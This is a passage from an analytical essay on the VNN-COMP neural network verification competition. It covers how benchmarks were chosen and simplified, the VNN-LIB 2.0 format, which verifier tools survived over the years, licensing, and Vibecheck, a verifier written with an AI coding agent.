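The range of problems has still widened. In 2022, according to König, six of VNN-COMP's 12 benchmarks tested the local robustness of image classifiers. In 2026, seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track did, or nine counting ReluSplitter and a benchmark in which a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some of the newer problems come from language. For safeNLP, the proposers took medical queries and questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around the embeddings of one sentence's variations.

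Such a proof covers the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, but not the language model that produced the embeddings. A new phrasing of the question could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general difficulty the "embedding gap" between the numbers a network receives and the objects they represent. Even so, safeNLP is much closer to how people use AI than a collision-avoidance network is.

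Other benchmarks involve generative networks and controllers. In cGAN, one network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. In cersyve, the verifier must prove a safety condition for every state that a control system can be in, not just for small regions around known examples.

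Proposers often had to change a realistic problem before the tools could handle it:

| Benchmark | Property | What the proposers changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Small changes to an image do not alter its class | Used few layers and a simpler way of rescaling values | Difficulty of verification |
| YOLO | A detector still finds the same object | Replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network | Simpler verification |
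| LSNC-ReLU | A quadrotor's controller is stable | Replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network | Leaves only ReLU to handle |
| NN4Sys | Errors of a learned database index stay small | Replaced a tree of networks with one larger network | Tools did not support switching between networks |
| LinearizeNN | An aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula | Added layers that carry the inputs through to the output | File format |
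| ml4acopf | Predictions for a power grid nearly satisfy its physical constraints | Built the constraints into the network | File format lacks sine and cosine |

These changes let more teams work on the problem, but a proof may no longer apply to the system that motivated it. Proving that the quadrotor is stable under an approximation of its motion does not guarantee that the real quadrotor is stable. For LinearizeNN and ml4acopf, the changes mainly restate the property, so this is less of a concern.

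### Signs of wear

Several established benchmarks are now too easy for the best tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered every question in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

Konstantin Kaulen entered his basic verifier, SuperSimple, partly to find benchmarks that are too easy. He argues that a benchmark has little value for measuring further progress if SuperSimple can solve nearly all of it. SuperSimple correctly answered 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track questions (46%), but 823 of those answers came from safeNLP. Without safeNLP, it solved 32% of the questions, so the overall figure exaggerates how easy the whole track is. About two-thirds of its correct answers were counterexamples, so its results are much better evidence that violations are easy to find than that proofs are easy.

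In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen proposed a way to reuse old benchmarks. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. In their description for VNN-COMP, they argue that many existing questions are too easy or too hard for modern verifiers and that the networks are too similar.

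It does this by targeting "stable" ReLUs, whose input is always positive or always negative for the allowed inputs. A verifier can treat these as straight lines and never has to split them. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU simply returns $z$. One could replace it with

$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

The result is the same as the original network's for every $z$, but each new ReLU can be active or inactive. If a verifier bounds the two new ReLUs separately with Wong and Kolter's triangles, then at $z = 2$ it allows each of them any value from 0 to 0.5. It then allows any result from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true value is 2. To remove this slack, the verifier has to check the active and inactive cases separately, and the original network did not have these cases.

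The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark starts from ACAS Xu and three older sets of image classifiers. In 2026, two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 120 questions, while SuperSimple solved only 52, so the benchmark still separates basic tools from advanced ones. But ReluSplitter makes familiar questions harder without changing the properties or making the questions more relevant to users.

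Another response is to build new questions with known answers, as SoundnessBench does. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes a framework for building questions whose construction mathematically guarantees their answers. The framework exposed a bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

Image classifiers are among the verification problems with the most left to solve. α,β-CROWN left 38% of the vision-transformer questions and 37% of those in Challenging Certified Training unanswered, its two worst results in the regular track. These rates are high partly because of how the questions were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team removed transformer questions that a fast method could already prove, and Kaulen deliberately included questions on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. Still, a researcher who wants an unsolved problem has good reason,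 beyond habit, to work on images.

### What the race for faster algorithms left out

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field put efficient algorithms first and treated languages for stating properties as secondary or unimportant. A faster verifier does not help an engineer who can't express what the network should do or connect the proof to the rest of the system.

Their main example is VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's old format for properties. It allowed only one network at a time, which rules out many useful questions. Consider monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output:

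$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

To check this, a verifier has to run the same network on two inputs and compare the results. With VNN-LIB 1.0, researchers first had to merge two copies of the network into one larger network.

The format also required a couple of thousand lines to express one line of mathematics about the robustness of an image classifier, because users had to list every pixel separately. Properties could not refer to a set of data, such as all the images in a test set. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that solve these problems by letting people write short, general properties and translating them for the verifiers.

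*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) changes the format to address several of the criticisms. Matthew Daggitt is an author of both papers. In the new version, users can declare several networks and state that two of them are identical, so a verifier can share its calculations between the copies. They can also refer to values inside a network and specify the type of number it uses, such as 32-bit or 64-bit.

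Roy and colleagues also gave VNN-LIB an exact mathematical meaning, which was difficult because the ONNX network format does not have one. They solved this by listing what any network format must provide, including its number types and the function that each network computes. VNN-LIB relies only on this list, so a new version of ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a system that checks definitions and proofs by computer.

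The new version has the same arithmetic operations as before, so ml4acopf would still need sine and cosine built into the network. Declaring that a network uses 32-bit numbers also doesn't make a verifier account for their rounding.

Developers adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. Every regular benchmark in 2026 was available in both the old and new versions of the format, and four benchmarks in the extended track used only the new one. But two of those four consist of new questions about the ACAS Xu networks. These networks are a sensible way to test a new format because they are small and every team knows them. Still, their reuse shows that a more expressive language doesn't by itself lead researchers to study new systems.

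### Were the rewards the cause?

Computational hardness clearly influenced the choice of problems, and it explains why the YOLO and vision-transformer benchmarks use such small networks. It does not explain why so many papers used ACAS Xu, because plenty of other problems are just as manageable. The cersyve networks, for example, have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, compared with five inputs and 13,000 parameters for ACAS Xu. Large networks can sometimes be verified too. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow changes to only a few pixels.

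The old file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, explains the shortage of properties that involve several networks, and the LinearizeNN and ml4acopf proposals give it as the reason for their changes. But the format could express the properties in safeNLP and cersyve, so it cannot explain why researchers concentrated on image robustness for so long.

Tool support is harder to separate from rewards. Researchers may avoid tanh networks because few verifiers support them, while developers may not add support because few papers or benchmarks use them. König's counts are consistent with both explanations. In the 2026 vote, all four benchmarks that required VNN-LIB 2.0 ended up in the extended track, while the only other new benchmark, which came in both the old and new formats, went straight into the regular track. This suggests that compatibility matters to voters, but five benchmarks are too few to rule out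 other reasons.

Funders and companies may also have influenced which problems the field studies. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge support from the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA, which fits the field's interest in aircraft and control systems. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark on predicting how long aircraft parts will last, citing the need to satisfy certification authorities. But the acknowledgements in Ladner and colleagues' paper also list general science funders in the United States and Germany, and they don't show who chose the problems. Military interests also wouldn't obviously explain the use of the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

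The clearest sign that rewards direct effort comes from NeuralSAT. In both 2025 and 2026, its developers entered every benchmark in the regular track and none in the extended track. Seven benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular track between those years, so the team entered them in 2026 and scored on five. The networks and properties were largely the same as the year before, so hardness and file formats can't easily explain the change. The promotion changed which benchmarks NeuralSAT entered, but it may not have led to any new development, because the two reports list the same version of the program.

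The 2027 competition may provide a better test, because the organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0, which would put benchmarks with several networks in the same format as the rest. If participants still leave them in the extended track, the file format will no longer be a plausible reason.

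## Who keeps the tools working after publication?

One senior researcher usually maintains a verifier, with a changing group of students. They regularly have to support new layer types and file formats, keep up with changes in the libraries the tool uses, and fix bugs that users report. Research groups seem to do this work mainly when it leads to another paper or a good competition result. Otherwise, they often stop maintaining the tool or write a new one. In 2026, two researchers using an AI coding agent showed how quickly a group can now write a new verifier.

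### Which verifiers came back?

VNN-COMP offers a convenient record of upkeep, because a team that enters has to get its tool running on that year's benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won all six ranked competitions, but a different tool came second every time:

| Year | Field | Second place | The same tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 teams, no ranking | – | – |
| 2021 | 12 tools | VeriNet | Absent |
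| 2022 | 11 tools | MN-BaB | Absent |
| 2023 | 7 tools | Marabou | Absent |
| 2024 | 8 tools | PyRAT | Third |
| 2025 | 7 tools | NeuralSAT | Fourth |
| 2026 | 13 tools | Vibecheck | Second |

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes twelve tools from the first VNN-COMP with rankings. Only three of them competed in 2025, and the same three competed in 2026.

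| Tool in 2021 | Commercial software it used | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi | First in 2025 and 2026 |
| NNV | MATLAB | Fifth in 2025 and 2026 |
| nnenum | None | Sixth in 2025, eleventh in 2026 |
| Marabou | Gurobi | Second in 2023, absent in 2025 and 2026 |
| VeriNet | Xpress | Third in 2022, absent in 2025 and 2026 |
| ERAN | Gurobi | Its group moved on to MN-BaB |
| OVAL | None | Absent in 2025 and 2026 |
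| DNNF | None | Absent in 2025 and 2026 |
| Venus, Debona | Gurobi | Absent in 2025 and 2026 |
| RPM, NV.jl | None | Absent in 2025 and 2026 |

A tool can leave the competition without being abandoned. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB as the main verifier for CTBench in 2025, three years after it came second in the competition, and compared it with Oval. Marabou's developers kept publishing, and Haoze Wu, a member of its 2021 team, co-authored the competition's 2025 and 2026 reports. Entering a tool again also doesn't prove that anyone has worked on it, since NeuralSAT's 2025 and 2026 entries list the same version.

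Recent turnover has been lower. All seven tools from 2025 returned in 2026, and six new ones entered. But one year is too short a period to show that verifiers now last longer.

Two of the three tools that survived long term come from the general chairs of VNN-COMP: Taylor Johnson, who leads NNV, and Stanley Bak, who wrote nnenum. They have reasons to keep entering the competition that other researchers lack, so the survival rate might have been even lower without them.

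The people who do the daily work change quickly. Huan Zhang is the only person on the α,β-CROWN team in both 2021 and 2026, and Johnson is the only one on the NNV team in both years. Bak worked on nnenum with one student in 2025 and with two other colleagues in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 versions of nnenum were in different people's GitHub accounts, so updating a downloaded 2025 copy would not have added the 2026 improvements.

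### What disappears with a tool

When a verifier is no longer maintained, users can lose abilities that its rivals do not have. ERAN was the only one of the twelve tools in the 2021 competition whose developers said it fully accounted for rounding error, except in the part done by Gurobi. This protection could make ERAN up to 64 times slower, because it required four times as many operations and used 64-bit numbers, which are up to 16 times slower than 32-bit numbers on some GPUs. The competition gave no extra points for it.

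PyRAT's developers make a similar promise, but in 2026 they limited it to calculations on a CPU. That year they also moved PyRAT from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU, so the promise may not cover some of its 2026 proofs.

A lower-ranked tool can also solve problems that a higher-ranked one misses. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of König's thesis, compares nnenum and PeregriNN on the fully connected networks in the 2022 competition. Each solved many problems that the other did not. PeregriNN did not enter in 2025 or 2026, and a user who has only nnenum does not get the answers that only PeregriNN found.

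### α,β-CROWN: upkeep as research

The α,β-CROWN team has kept its verifier current by publishing a series of machine-learning papers, each adding a method to it. The verifier is built on auto_LiRPA, the public library for bound propagation. GenBaB later extended branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds by excluding impossible combinations of values.

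In 2025 the team added a framework, Clip-and-Verify. It removes parts of a case that the verifier has already proved safe, so later steps have less to examine. In the 2025 competition report, Kaulen and colleagues repeat the team's claim that this cut total running time by more than half on a set of control problems. A paper on the method was already under review.

For this team, improving the tool is often publishable research. That probably helped the project survive when its members left and Zhang moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Illinois. But some necessary work isn't new enough for a paper, such as the correction to average pooling in auto_LiRPA, which mattered more to users than many new methods would have.

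The team also received credit from VNN-COMP (2021), whose award certificate names it the overall winner and the winner of five categories. VNN-COMP also invites sponsors to fund cash prizes.

There is some evidence that α,β-CROWN has users outside universities. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, has offered an interface to it since its first 2026 release. *MathWorks' Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to use it on collision-avoidance networks. MathWorks probably expected customers to use the interface, since it built and documented it, but the example does not show how many do. Other developers also depend on the team's work, as NeuralSAT and SuperSimple both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA.

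### Marabou: a tool paper every five years

Marabou's developers kept updating it and published tool papers on it at CAV in 2019 and 2024. It began as the successor to Reluplex, but by 2021 the Reluplex algorithm was only one component. That year's version first tightened the bounds with a newer method, then divided its processors into two groups. One group passed the problem to Gurobi, and the other ran a new procedure that the team had submitted for publication. Separate papers had introduced many of these additions, and a later tool paper could describe how they worked together.

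The group can also use the tool to test new ideas. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) concerns analyses that run many similar queries on one network. To find the largest $\varepsilon$ at which an image is robust, for example, a program might try 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.015. Existing verifiers usually start each search from scratch.

The new technique records combinations of ReLU states that cannot contain a counterexample. Suppose the verifier has shown at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ that no counterexample makes the third ReLU active and the seventh inactive. Every input allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so the verifier can skip that combination at 0.01. The technique works with any verifier that uses branch and bound, but its developers implemented it in Marabou. They would get little credit for this in the competition, because it scores each question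 separately.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have since built an independent checker for Marabou's proofs. They argue that it could help bring neural network verifiers into interactive theorem provers, programs in which people write proofs that a computer checks. This would give Marabou a use that does not depend on being faster than α,β-CROWN.

### NNV: more kinds of network, then a rewrite

NNV's repository dates from August 2018. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, 135 people had bookmarked it by January 2026, and there were 59 copies for separate development. The latest change was made that month. Bookmarks are a weak measure of use, but the copies suggest that at least some people wanted to modify the program.

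The NNV team has mostly extended the tool to new kinds of problems. Earlier papers covered recurrent networks, networks that label each part of an image, and networks that control physical systems. The latest version, NNV3, adds support for graph networks, videos, fairness properties and small changes to a network's weights. Each extension can support a separate paper, and successive tool papers then describe the expanded tool.

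In 2026 the four people who entered NNV also entered n2v, which reimplements it in Python instead of MATLAB. They wanted to make it easier to adopt for machine-learning researchers, most of whom use Python and its PyTorch library. Ladner and colleagues report that n2v scored on 21 benchmarks and NNV on 19, but n2v gave 16% fewer correct answers. The team can't yet retire NNV without losing some capability, so for now they have two tools to maintain.

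The competition entries for these three tools don't list the grants that paid for their maintenance. There is also little direct evidence in this field on whether hiring or grant committees reward maintenance. The studies of citations and shared artifacts come from software engineering, and their results are mixed.

### Licences and closed code

Even a well-maintained verifier can be hard for others to use. Each of the top seven tools in 2026 depended at least partly on commercial or closed software:

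- α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use Gurobi, although α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks.
- NNV and CORA need MATLAB.
- PyRAT's source code is closed. CEA-List offers a free academic licence for research.

The highest-placed tool without such a dependency was n2v, in eighth place. It uses HiGHS, a free solver, for linear problems.

Licences do not seem to explain which tools survived. Two of the seven tools that used commercial software in 2021 were still competing in 2026, as was one of the five that did not use any. The sample is too small to rule out an effect.

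A closed licence matters more once a tool's developers stop maintaining it. If the α,β-CROWN team stopped, someone else could update its public code for a new version of PyTorch, but nobody outside CEA-List could do the same for PyRAT without permission. David Shriver's Agate falls between the two because he provides the full source code on request.

A tool can also gain recognition before its code is public. VeriNet's developers planned to release their competition code in late August 2021, more than a month after the organisers had announced the results. In the meantime, other researchers knew that VeriNet had placed second but could not examine the version that had competed.

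Separate competition versions also become harder to run over time, because they stay fixed while libraries change. At least five teams in 2021 named an exact version of this kind for reproducing their results.

Testing a newer version costs money. According to Brix and colleagues, most of the cloud machines cost about three dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, one full run would cost about $440 if the tool used all the time the 2026 benchmarks allow, and ten full runs during development would cost about $4,400. In 2022 a laboratory at ETH Zürich paid for the teams' test runs. Teams with a suitable server of their own can now avoid the cost.

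### DNNV and Agate

David Shriver tried to make verifiers easier to reuse with DNNV, a framework that gives them a common interface. DNNV loads a network and a property once, simplifies the network where possible and handles the differences between tools.

Such a framework also needs constant upkeep, because a change in any verifier can break its connection to the framework. *Ecosyste.ms' dnnv* lists eight contributors, a small group to keep up with a dozen verifiers, and only one of them used an academic email address. VNN-COMP's standard file formats have since reduced the need for a translator, because developers who want to compete must now support those formats themselves.

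Shriver and two colleagues at the University of Virginia also built DNNF on top of DNNV and entered it in the 2021 competition. DNNF only looked for counterexamples, but it could handle properties that relate a network's output directly to its input, such as $y > x$, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated DNNF's latest code change to August 2022.

Shriver returned in 2026 with Agate, this time without an institutional affiliation. Agate combines a network and its property into one larger network, an approach that Shriver compares to DNNF's. It then runs an attack and a simple complete method at the same time. Shriver calls it an early implementation, and it did not yet support strict inequalities or some network operations. Shriver expanded Agate's tests after the counterexample bug that left it in last place. A larger team might have caught the bug before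 the deadline.

In ordinary software verification, a community shares the work that DNNV left to a few people. *SoSy-Lab's FM Meets AI* describes the FM-Tools Marketplace, a community-maintained catalogue that SV-COMP uses. It gives people and AI agents access to more than 60 verifiers, which they can run in an isolated environment without setting up each one by hand. Neural network verification could copy this fairly easily, since VNN-COMP teams already write installation scripts every year.

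### How Vibecheck came second

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted in conversation with an AI model, which wrote the code. Bak wrote about the experience in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

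Vibecheck combines many techniques from earlier verifiers. It uses zonotopes, which track how different values depend on the same input. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic gives a range of $[-2, 2]$ for $x - x$, whereas a zonotope gives exactly 0. Vibecheck also uses star sets, which are regions described by linear inequalities, as do nnenum and NNV. Like α-CROWN, it adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU to make the final bound as tight as possible. Gurobi solves some of the remaining problems. Vibecheck also has a GPU solver for splitting cases, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

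The tool came second in both tracks in 2026. It scored 574 out of 600 points in the extended track and gave no incorrect results in the regular track.

Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool from the same laboratory. Bak and colleagues published on nnenum's methods in 2020, and the team was still improving it in 2026. Vibecheck earned more than four times nnenum's score after two months. The tools were built for different uses, which explains part of the difference. Vibecheck runs on a GPU and attempted every benchmark, while nnenum runs on an ordinary processor and entered only 12.

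A beginner might not have been able to do the same. Bak had written a verifier, proposed benchmarks and helped run the competition for years. Wehbe and Bak also had unusually good conditions for working with a coding agent. Earlier benchmarks were public, and so was the code of several strong competing verifiers. A program can count solved questions after each change and check counterexamples by running the network. When two tools give different answers, the developers know where to look for a bug. An agent would get much less useful feedback if it had to build a verifier for a new kind of system with no benchmark.

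### What a tool paper is worth now

Vibecheck became the second-best general verifier without a research paper, and Ladner and colleagues cite only its blog post and code repository. Its ranking shows that a team no longer needs years of publications on a tool to make it competitive.

That weakens one reason for valuing tool papers. A reviewer could once assume that a verifier that supports many kinds of network took years of engineering that few other groups could repeat. If two experts can now combine the known methods in two months, such a verifier is less remarkable. CAV and TACAS may also receive many more tool papers.

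A short development time would be a poor reason to reject a tool paper, because users benefit from a good verifier however long it took to write. Reviewers could instead ask for evidence that remains hard to produce, such as results on questions with known answers, proofs checked by an independent program, or successful use of the tool by people outside the team.

The most obvious question is whether Vibecheck's results can be trusted. It reported 1,947 proofs in the regular track, and no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of them. Its perfect result on SAT ReLU, where the answers were known in advance, is better evidence. Neither result rules out bugs in code that these benchmarks rarely run. The risk may be higher if the developers have not read all the code closely, and they don't state in their competition entry how much of it they reviewed.

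Checking may also take less work. Outside this field, *Anthropic's LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. Proving that a verifier's bounds are always correct is a different task, but a team could start with something small, such as a proof checker, and have an AI model prove that the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

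Tools need support long after publication. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) note in *Position* that developers who used vibe coding for general software reported security problems, repeated rewriting and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). Newer models may have reduced these problems, and Vibecheck is too new for anyone to know whether it has them. Coding agents can also help maintain tools, for example by updating an old verifier for a new library or file format. Someone still has to decide which bug reports matter, pay for the tests and take responsibility for the result.

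New algorithms are harder to assess. Most of Vibecheck's listed methods came from earlier research, including work by the α,β-CROWN and NNV teams. If its GPU solver turns out to be new, the project will have produced an algorithm as well as a tool. It is unclear from Vibecheck's competition entry whether the idea for the solver came from the developers or the model.

Quick rewrites could reduce the harm when a group stops maintaining a verifier. A researcher who wants to restore ERAN's protection against rounding error might be able to rebuild it with an agent in weeks. But quick rewrites could also make maintenance less rewarding. PyRAT, which its team had developed for years, would have come second in 2026 without Vibecheck. If a newcomer can take that place in two months, groups may prefer to start a new tool every few years, and users would have to learn and test each replacement.
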